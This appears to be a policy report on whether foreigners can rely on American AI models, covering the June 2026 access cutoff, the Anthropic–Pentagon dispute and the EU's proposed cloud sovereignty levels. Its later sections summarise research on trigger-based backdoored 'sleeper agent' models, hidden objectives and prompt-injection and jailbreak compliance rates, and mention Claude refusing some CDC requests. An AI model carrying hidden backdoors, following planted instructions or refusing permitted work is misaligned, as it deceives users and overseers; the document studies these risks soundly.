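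Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the department had acted on its own assessment of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that, unlike a licence decision, an "is informed" letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He expected more rules on frontier models. For the time being, the framework was the president's executive order of 2 June, which lets developers volunteer to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies that did not volunteer knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In a letter published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026), senators were still asking the administration in August for its standards and legal authorities, which the November rule did not supply.

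### A prosecutor's email and a ban on Chinese owners

Europeans were already talking about an American "kill switch" a year before the June order, because the Associated Press had reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the British prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Trump had imposed sanctions on Khan that February, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions forbid American companies to provide services to the people they name.

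Many people retold this as an American company cutting off an international court. Microsoft denied that, saying it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The denial and the report are compatible, since the official lost his account but the court kept its services. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators closed the account. The reach of the sanctions was still uncertain in October 2025, when the German press reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

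Sanctions give Washington a firmer legal basis than export controls do, because they cover services of every kind, whether or not remote use counts as an export. They usually apply to named people and organisations or to countries under embargo, so they pose little risk to the Lisbon hospital but much more to an international tribunal or a company that trades with Iran. Khan's case is also better evidence than the June order that Washington will use American technology companies to punish foreigners for their decisions. In June, Washington asked nothing of any foreign government, and its allies lost access as a side effect of a quarrel with an American company.

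Anthropic has also cut off foreign customers without any government order. It had never offered its models in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other countries it does not serve. It reasoned that Beijing could compel such companies to share data or help its intelligence services. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

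If a Chinese group bought the Lisbon hospital, the doctors would lose Anthropic's models even though they had done nothing differently. But they could anticipate this, because Anthropic published its criterion and anyone can compare it with a list of shareholders. The June order gave foreign customers no criterion they could check.

### How much eighteen days can prove

Critics of American providers argue that foreigners cannot rely on American models because Washington has shown that it will cut off their access. Defenders answer that it has done so only once, for less than three weeks, and that the cutoff harmed the United States too much to be worth repeating.

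Rozenshtein predicted on 15 June that the government would want a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A settlement came two weeks later. Competitors had begun advertising immediately. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and Japan's Sakana AI promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat these releases as responses to the ban, but only the marketing can have been a response, because a frontier model can't be trained in a day. They also say that the ban destroyed trust that will be hard to rebuild, but their evidence is mostly about what sellers did, which is a poor guide to how customers reacted.

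Lost revenue shortened the ban but did not prevent it, nor did it stop Anthropic from turning away Chinese-owned customers. A government or company will evidently give up a good deal of money when it believes it is protecting national security, and a foreign customer cannot tell how much it would give up.

The quick reversal and the narrowness of the order are more reassuring. Foreigners lost access to Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days, but kept Opus 4.8, the company's previous model. Few hospitals had probably built anything important on Fable 5 by then, and those that had could go back to the older model. But nobody has yet seen Washington bar foreigners from a model that thousands of organisations have used for a year. That would do far more damage, which is also a reason to think it less likely.

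Defenders also point out that the shutdown hit Americans, and that an order that takes a tool away from voters and companies at home creates pressure to lift it. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. The order gave every American provider a reason to build a nationality check. Once such checks work, the next order can leave Americans online, and foreign users would lose their most effective lobby. The exemption of 26 June was already a step in that direction, since it restored Mythos 5 to American organisations while European ones were still waiting.

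The way the department acted counts against all this. Hoefer distinguishes two tests it might have applied. Under the first, the government restricts a model only if it adds substantially to what an adversary can already do with other tools, so orders would be rare. Under the second, a dangerous ability is reason enough to restrict a model, even if rival models share it, and nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call dangerous. Hoefer acknowledges a case for the second test, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. Anthropic's evidence about rival models matters only under the first test. The department has not said which test it uses, so customers cannot estimate whether the next model they buy is at risk.

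Customers also got no notice or compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that government users and businesses in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Cloud companies often promise that a service will work 99.9% of the time, which allows just under nine hours of failure a year. An 18-day outage would use up nearly fifty years of that allowance. But providers' contracts commonly excuse them when they stop a service to obey the law, so the customer bears the loss.

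Saying that this has happened once is also a slight undercount. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI first gave its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. Most of the world, including Americans, had to wait. This required no letter from the Commerce Department, and no customer lost access to a model they already had. Informal requests like this may well affect foreigners more often than formal orders.

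How far foreigners can rely on American models therefore depends on what they use them for. The Lisbon hospital can sensibly use one for discharge letters if it has tested a substitute, because an older or weaker model also writes them well. A national cyber defence agency, however, wants Mythos 5 because nothing else finds software flaws as well, and it would need the model most during an attack, when three weeks is a very long time. For that agency, the critics are right that one demonstration is enough, because however rarely Washington withdraws access, it can do so overnight and has not said when it would.

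### What Europe did about GPS

American officials could respond with a promise not to do it again. Europe has faced a promise of that kind before, over satellite navigation.

The US military built and runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) and provides a civilian signal for free. During the 1990s it deliberately made that signal less accurate, so civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres while American forces had a much more accurate signal. In February 1999 the European Commission proposed a separate civilian system, Galileo, partly so that European transport would not depend on a foreign military's goodwill.

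Washington then offered assurances about GPS. In May 2000 President Bill Clinton ordered the military to stop blurring the signal. In September 2007 the US government announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to blur it. This was a stronger assurance, because a later president could not reverse it by signing an order. However, the military could still jam the signal in a particular region.

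In late 2007, weeks after the American announcement, EU governments agreed to spend €3.4 billion of public money on Galileo, whose private backers had failed to agree on terms. The governments acted partly out of distrust, but they also wanted the contracts and engineering jobs. Still, one of the best assurances a supplier could give did not persuade them to stop. Galileo began service in December 2016, almost 18 years after the Commission had proposed it.

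Ordinary Europeans, however, kept using GPS throughout those years, and most phones now combine it with Galileo. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, receivers fell back on the American signal. Joint European ownership also did not protect every partner. Britain helped pay for and build Galileo but lost access to its encrypted government signal when it left the EU.

So the American assurances satisfied drivers but not governments. AI providers would struggle to offer assurances even that strong. The United States could launch satellites that were incapable of blurring a signal, but a company that runs a closed model on its own servers can always refuse a request. Replacing an AI model is also harder than replacing a navigation system. Galileo could take almost 18 years to go from proposal to service and still be useful, because finding a position on a map is the same task it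 was in 1999. But the cost of training a leading AI model grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold every year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A European model that matched Fable 5 in 2044 would be obsolete.

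## Whether American labs and their models serve US security interests

American AI labs sell their models to the US military, and their leaders say they want the United States to stay ahead of China. In 2026 the US government punished a lab that refused its terms. The evidence that the models themselves favour the United States in what they write is much weaker and comes from a different kind of research, but people who distrust American AI often treat the labs' ties to the government and their leaders' statements as proof of it.

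### Sales to the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 they have also had Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer, though these sums are modest for companies that take in billions.

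The labs used to put more limits on military work. OpenAI's public rules banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025.

The limits Anthropic did set mostly protected Americans. By January 2026 its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. The surveillance limit did not cover people of other nationalities, such as the Portuguese, though AI makes the same surveillance of them possible.

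OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left military decisions to the government. In March 2026 he told employees that they might approve of American strikes on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but that they "don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript that Techdirt quotes.

Labs outside the United States also have military customers. Mistral signed a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry in January 2026, so a hospital that wants a supplier with no military business would have to reject Mistral too. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic would directly affect the Lisbon doctors only if it changed the product they use, and Claude Gov is a separate product. A foreign ministry has more reason to object, because its plans may be among the foreign intelligence that Claude helps to analyse.

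### What the labs say they want

In July 2024 Altman argued in the *Washington Post* for a democratic vision of AI, led by the United States and its allies, against an authoritarian one. That October, Amodei proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* an "entente" of democracies that would use a lead in AI to gain military superiority over their rivals and share AI's benefits with countries that joined them. In May 2025 OpenAI launched a programme to help build data centres abroad in coordination with the US government.

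The US government wants much the same thing. A July 2025 White House order made it American policy to spread American AI around the world, partly to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

The labs' statements deserve some skepticism. Their audience includes the officials who decide on chip exports, power supplies and public contracts, and talking about beating China requires no sacrifice. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is better evidence of sincerity, because the company gave up revenue to impose it.

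An ally need not find this aim threatening, since Amodei's entente is meant to strengthen democracies such as Portugal. A dispute between two democracies is a harder case. Trump has repeatedly demanded Greenland from Denmark, and a Danish official cannot tell from an essay about autocracies what an American lab would do for Washington in that dispute.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him three days to accept.

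Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later observed that the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security, while the label treated it as a threat.

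Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. Altman said the agreement respected similar limits.

Hegseth used two different laws to apply the label, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled almost entirely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then, the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and their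 remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

In the other case, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the law in her case, which defines a supply chain risk more narrowly. Anthropic won that case, but the second label remains in force.

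On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers argue that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials support a rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

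### Resistance and punishment

Foreigners can find this story reassuring. An American lab publicly refused its own government's demand and estimated that this could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. A judge then found that the government had broken the law. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor. The day after Lin's ruling, the Indian weekly Open published *The Claude War*, with a headline saying that Anthropic had taken on the Pentagon "and won".

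A month later Anthropic lost in court in Washington, and the same events support a gloomier view. If the government will treat an American company this way over two contract clauses, it is unlikely to tolerate one that takes a foreign customer's side. Other labs can see what happened to Anthropic when it refused, and the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whichever company replaces it will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

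Both accounts are accurate, but they concern different fears. After February 2026, people who think the labs willingly serve the American state should be less worried, while those who think the labs have too much to lose by refusing it have more reason to worry, even though Anthropic did refuse. Anthropic also refused on behalf of soldiers, civilians in war zones and Americans under surveillance, and nobody has yet seen a lab accept losses on this scale to protect foreign users' data or access.

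Washington has shown in this dispute that it can punish a lab for refusing its demands and force it to withdraw models, but not yet that it can make an unwilling lab retrain a model to behave differently. The government punished Anthropic in February, and the June 2026 order forced the company to switch off two models. But Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic never accepted his clause.

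### The maker as a security risk

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may matter more to foreigners than the result. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic had answered that it has no kill switch for Claude once the model is running on government systems, and Lin found this undisputed. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The Pentagon has to take new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government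 users asked. In one incident discussed in the California case, Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem.

The majority's reasoning about the Pentagon would also apply to the Portuguese health ministry. If an outside company trains each new version of the model the ministry's hospitals use, it can build in restrictions that they have not agreed to. By the majority's reasoning, that is a security risk even if the company means well.

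The ministry is more exposed than the Pentagon was. Claude Gov's monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot interfere with the model. The commercial version has safeguards that check for harmful use in real time and sometimes intervene. The ministry also has to worry about orders the company might receive from a foreign government, whereas the Pentagon is part of that government.

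European officials who want to exclude American suppliers could quote the ruling, but it is narrow. The judges asked whether the Pentagon had enough support for its decision under one American statute, and they largely left it to the president and the secretary to weigh the military risks. They did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or intended to.

The argument is also too broad, since every developer, including Mistral and DeepSeek, shapes its model through training. At the May hearing, two judges raised the Pentagon's complaint that Claude is opaque, but Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) points out that this is true of AI models in general. A government that applied the argument consistently could trust only models it had trained itself, or old versions that nobody could change any more.

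### The orders of 2 and 5 June

The White House had turned the same concern into policy on 5 June, when Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It requires them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they may grant waivers of up to a year.

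The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says the directive is widely seen as a response to the fight with Anthropic. The timing fits, since the Pentagon had told Anthropic two days earlier that it was keeping the label. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the directive as an attempt to compel AI companies to comply with the administration's policies.

Trump also complained in the directive that earlier administrations had created "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". A European minister could use that complaint and the clause on blocking almost word for word to argue for digital sovereignty. A week after the directive, the Commerce Department caused foreign customers to lose access to Fable 5 overnight, which is the kind of loss the directive is meant to prevent for American soldiers.

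Three days before the directive, Trump had signed an executive order on testing new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which deals mainly with hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

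The scheme makes sense as a defence, since American hospitals and banks should be warned before criminals get hold of a model that can find thousands of software flaws. But the NSA also looks for flaws in foreign systems, and the scheme may let it see what a new model can find before any foreign defender does. Allied governments have no guaranteed place among the partners.

The order also states that its section on model releases does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Even so, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) titled its commentary "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". The disclaimer does not limit powers under other laws, such as the export law behind the June 2026 order.

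### Whether the models favour their home country

A model can pick up a national slant by accident from mostly American training text, or from the developer's staff, whose assumptions influence which answers they reward later in training. A government can also demand a slant. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The nearest American equivalent, a Trump order of July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and lists diversity policies among the ideas to keep out. It applies only to federal purchases, but a lab that trains one model for everyone might find it simplest to sell the same model abroad.

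The best-known official test covers Chinese models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. CAISI ran downloaded copies on its own servers, so the slant came from the models' weights, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

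CAISI found bigger gaps in security. Agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they read. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results show weak safeguards, which would help Chinese and American criminals equally.

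CAISI was hardly neutral. Howard Lutnick, whose department it belongs to, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also tested for the Chinese government's misleading narratives but not for the US government's. Its evaluation is good evidence that DeepSeek's models had a Chinese slant, but it does not show whether American models have an American one.

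In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University and elsewhere ran a more even-handed test. They asked 19 models to describe nearly 4,000 political figures in the six official UN languages, then measured how favourable each description was. Models from different parts of the world favoured different values, and the same model's judgements also changed with the language of the question. American models differed among themselves too, particularly over progressive values. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington dictates their views, though they could all still share assumptions that only a foreigner would notice.

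The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested the foreign policy advice of seven models, five American, one French and one Chinese. It used 400 expert-written scenarios on subjects such as military escalation and alliances, and varied the countries involved. The Chinese model, Qwen2, recommended significantly more escalation than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but so did two American models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small model from Meta. The models often gave China and Russia more cautious advice than they gave the United States and Britain.

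It is hard to say whom that last pattern would serve. A model that readily advises Washington to use force may just be reproducing what its training data says about American foreign policy, and its advice could harm the United States.

These studies suggest that where a model comes from affects its values, and that Chinese models follow their government's positions on sensitive subjects. None of them shows an American lab training a model to favour Washington. They all tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so a ministry choosing a model today would have to run its own tests.

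### What a buyer can and cannot detect

A slant that appears in many answers is fairly easy to find. The Lisbon hospital could write several hundred questions in pairs that differ in only one detail, such as whether a drug's manufacturer is American or German, and count how often the recommendation changes.

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the request mentioned nothing political, and 27% of the time when it was told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The increase is a reason for Tibetan engineers to avoid the model whatever the cause, which is much harder to establish. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely an accidental result of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line than deliberate sabotage.

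Ordinary testing can easily miss deliberately hidden behaviour. If the hospital tries 1,000 typical cases and finds no fault, it can be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than about three in 1,000 such cases. But that figure covers only cases like the ones it tried. A developer could train a model to behave well until it meets a trigger, such as a particular name or date, and the hospital would have to guess the trigger to see the bad behaviour.

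In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training on examples that brought out the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, and so to hide the behaviour better.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a machine-learning classifier can contain a planted backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. The proof covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and nobody is known to have built such a backdoor into a commercial chatbot. But it means that nobody can promise, as a general rule, that enough testing will find every backdoor.

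Access to a model's internals helps auditors find hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth failed, having only been able to question the model and read its answers. A hospital that rents a closed model is in the fourth team's position. Downloading an open-weight model would give it the weights, but usually not the training data, where a deliberate slant may be easiest to find.

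## What makes an AI service sovereign, and how the EU would define it

Governments, cloud companies and AI developers use "sovereign" to mean at least four different things. *Self-sufficiency* means making everything domestically, from the chips to the chatbot. *Legal jurisdiction* means only domestic courts and authorities can give the supplier orders. *Operational control* means the customer, or someone it trusts, runs the system, so that no outsider can change or stop it. The *ability to switch* means the customer can replace a lost supplier before the loss does serious damage.

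A service can have one of these without the others. If the Lisbon hospital runs a Chinese open-weight model in its basement, it has operational control but very little self-sufficiency. If it buys a chatbot from a Portuguese firm that resells Fable 5, Portuguese law governs the contract, but the June 2026 order would still have stopped the service. If it uses an American chatbot and keeps a tested substitute ready, it can switch, but American investigators can still demand the records. Nobody is fully self-sufficient, since even the United States needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its chips.

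The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, defines digital sovereignty as the EU's capacity for strategic independence in the digital domain "while remaining open and connected to global networks". According to *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a European Parliament Research briefing of 18 November, the centre divides sovereignty into four dimensions: people's rights and skills, competitive markets, secure infrastructure and software, and legitimate governance. The definition rules out self-sufficiency as a goal, but it is too broad to help a hospital choose between two contracts.

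The philosopher Luciano Floridi gave a more usable account in *The Fight for Digital Sovereignty* (2020). He treats sovereignty as a form of control, meaning the ability to influence something and to check and correct it when it deviates. Control comes in degrees, and its holders can pool it or transfer it. Whether an AI service is sovereign therefore depends on who controls which parts of it, and how much. For example, a hospital that can retrain a model has more control over it than one that can only cancel a subscription.

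### Sovereignty as a product

American cloud companies now sell cloud services as sovereign. In January 2026 Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg. It has German-registered companies and staff who live in the EU, but Amazon owns it. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, a cloud provider that runs Google's software, and Google has a minority stake. Both services are labelled sovereign, but their operators have different owners, which affects who can give them orders.

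A seller can call its product sovereign by picking whichever meaning of the word the product satisfies, usually the location of the data, and leave the customer to assume the rest. Critics call this "sovereignty washing", and the European Commission largely agrees. It writes in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the text of the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), that these tailored versions do not solve the core problems, which are the reach of foreign law and the possibility that someone will degrade or cut off the service.

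That is too harsh on the better offers, since a separate European operator that locks out its American supplier does reduce both risks. But customers can't tell the better offers from the worse ones by their names. A Commission official explained that the law was meant to make sovereignty well-defined and measurable, not to exclude companies (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU cloud law faces strong lobbying despite momentum, senior official says*).

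### The four assurance levels

The Commission presented CADA on 3 June 2026. Mondaq's law firm article *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* points out that a leading American model was suspended nine days later, which gave the plan more urgency than any publicity could have. CADA was therefore not a response to the June order, though it does address that kind of event.

Much of the proposal is about building data centres and funding research. The part on sovereignty would grade cloud services sold to public bodies on four assurance levels. The table simplifies the criteria listed in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

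| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks | The provider itself | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |
| Customer data | Stay in the EU unless the customer requires otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | Sensitive data stay in the EU without exception |
| Staff | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | In the EU; EU citizens if the customer requires it | EU citizens | EU citizens |
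| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed if the provider can block interference | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the country | Barred |
| Foreign software | Allowed | Allowed with code audits and an exit plan | Allowed with code audits and an exit plan | Allowed only if no foreign party controls its development |
| Origin of the hardware | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

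Level 1 requires little of an American company beyond a European subsidiary, European servers and decent security. Its only test of foreign law is that a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reports since 2021, so the test seems aimed at Chinese companies. It does not cover laws like the CLOUD Act or orders to stop a service, so an American provider could obey another order like the one of June 2026 and keep its level 1 grade.

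Level 2 does cover those cases, because a foreign-controlled provider must show that its owner cannot restrict the service, that no foreign state or company can reach customer data or disrupt the service, and that it will not have to enforce foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not accept. An official in Karim Khan's position should therefore be able to keep his email account. The annexes' guidance for auditors is even stricter and calls for evidence that the provider is unable to comply with a foreign request "legally, technically and operationally".

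From level 3 upwards, the test is who controls the company. EU law defines control as the ability to exercise decisive influence, directly or through other companies. Auditors would trace every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes and look for vetoes, loans and long supply contracts that give someone similar power. Level 4 extends the test to the software. No foreign party may control how it develops, who fixes its security holes or whether it continues to exist.

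Auditors would check that the servers are in the EU, but not who designed the chips inside them. This is a large omission for AI, because so much of the world's computing power comes from Nvidia, but it is hard to avoid, since a ban on American chips would leave almost no AI service to grade. The omission matters less for a sudden cut-off. If Washington banned chip exports to Portugal tomorrow, the chips already in Lisbon would keep running, whereas a closed model would stop working if access to it were banned. The damage from a chip ban would come over several years, as the chips wore out and the hospital could not buy more. The Commission leaves chips mainly to a separate law. CADA gives European hardware only a small advantage in tenders for innovative services, where European content of all kinds could earn at most 15 of 120 points.

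The criteria address worries about data and about being cut off, but not about a model's allegiance, because they don't cover what a model writes. A model with a strong national slant could therefore still run on a level 4 cloud.

### Who assesses the risk, and who must obey

Each member state would have a year after the law enters into force to determine which of its public activities help preserve "public order", and whether each of those needs level 2, 3 or 4. It would repeat the assessment every two years. The EU's institutions would do the same for their own activities. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* stresses that the assessment stays with the member states, but the European Commission would set the method and could impose a different level if it thought a government had chosen badly.

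All other public bodies would have to use level 1 services. Private companies could choose to carry out similar assessments, and the Commission could later require them in critical sectors. If the Lisbon hospital is public, Portugal would have to assess each of its activities. The system that runs the emergency department probably helps preserve public order, but a chatbot that tidies up discharge letters may not, in which case level 1 would be enough. The hospital would have at most 12 months to change cloud services if an assessment required it.

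A public body could ignore the levels if no recognised service met its needs and no reasonable alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The first exemption could matter a great deal for AI, because it is easiest to claim where dependence on an American model is greatest. A cyber defence agency that wanted Mythos 5, for example, could argue that no comparable service exists.

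Providers would choose and pay their own auditors for levels 2 to 4. The authority in the country where the provider has its main European establishment would then review the evidence. That country would probably be Ireland for Microsoft and Google, and Luxembourg for Amazon. *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026), a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, warns that American companies could win contracts in the more lenient member states. As a partial safeguard against lenient grading, other countries' authorities would have 60 days to object and could take the dispute to the Commission. The proposal has less protection against a government deciding that few of its activities affect public order.

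### The exception for associated countries

Level 3 bars foreign control, but the Commission could make an exception for providers from an "associated third country". The country would have to meet six conditions:

1. The Commission has found that it protects personal data adequately.
2. It has no powers over the provider that conflict with EU rules on access to non-personal data.
3. It cannot make the provider disrupt a service or enforce sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.
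4. It does not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
5. Its own market is open to European cloud companies.
6. It gives European-controlled cloud services equivalent access to its public contracts.

The United States at most partly meets the first condition, since the current decision covers only companies that have joined the Data Privacy Framework. It plainly fails the third, because its sanctions law can require American companies to drop a customer. The June 2026 order is strong evidence that it also fails the fourth.

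Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are the obvious candidates, because the Commission discussed its plans with them while drafting. Even they might struggle to meet the conditions if these were read literally, since many countries have their own sanctions laws, which do not always match the EU's. Much would depend on how generously the Commission interpreted the conditions, and the Court of Justice has twice found it too generous to the United States on data transfers.

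### Grading three offers

Suppose the Lisbon hospital has three offers for its discharge-letter chatbot, and Portugal has not yet decided which level it needs.

The first comes from a large American cloud company, whose German subsidiary would run the chatbot in Frankfurt. It should reach level 1, and Blancato agrees that the big American companies would qualify. Level 2 is much harder because the subsidiary would have to show that its parent cannot access the hospital's data. Microsoft's Anton Carniaux told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee something very similar. If only staff in Europe had access and the system could run disconnected from the parent, the company could at least argue for level 2, but the outcome would depend on how strictly an auditor interpreted the requirement that foreign access be "prevented".

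The second offer is from a majority-European operator that runs American software, as S3NS does. Blancato thinks such partnerships could qualify for level 2, and the text may allow them to reach level 3. If the American partner has a small stake and no vetoes, an auditor could find that it does not control the operator, and level 3 allows American software if there are code audits, blocks on remote tampering and a plan for replacing the software. But the annexes also treat an important long-term supply contract as a possible source of control when it is combined with other ties, and a licence for software the operator can't do without might count as such a contract. A note in the annexes says that joint ventures with foreign companies "can qualify for this level", but it is unclear which level this means. The partnerships can't qualify for level 4 because the American company decides how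 its software develops. If the US government ordered that company to stop supplying updates, the chatbot could keep running for a while, but with more and more unpatched security holes.

The third offer is an open-weight model on a European-owned cloud that uses Nvidia chips. With EU citizens as staff and the right certificates, it could reach level 3. The chips themselves would not count against it, but they depend on Nvidia's CUDA software, and the exclusion covers only hardware. Read strictly, level 4 would rule out a service that needs CUDA, because an American company controls CUDA's development.

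The criteria also do not mention model weights, because the Commission wrote them for cloud services. EU law defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers produced by training, so it is unclear whether they would count as software. If they do, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba would probably fail at level 4, though the operator could argue that it has its own copy and can retrain it freely. Otherwise, the same model could run inside a level 4 service with no sovereignty check on who made it.

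The hospital would probably get the strongest protection from the third offer and the best model from the first, but the grades would not measure model quality.

### Too weak or too strict

Critics attack the levels from both sides. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future argue that the rules are more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. About 70% of public activities would fall under level 1, which American companies can meet, and level 2 leaves room for their "sovereign" partnerships. Blancato estimates that only about 1% of public-sector data would need level 4.

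The European Commission replies in the proposal that most public services do not need the highest levels, and that companies in regulated industries tend to copy what governments demand. The first point is reasonable, since a foreign spy would gain little from a town library's events calendar. The second is a prediction, and it works against the Commission if governments mostly demand level 1, because companies would then copy that. Irion's 70% is a share of activities, not of spending, so the effect on the market could be larger than the figure suggests, depending mainly on how many big contracts governments placed at level 3.

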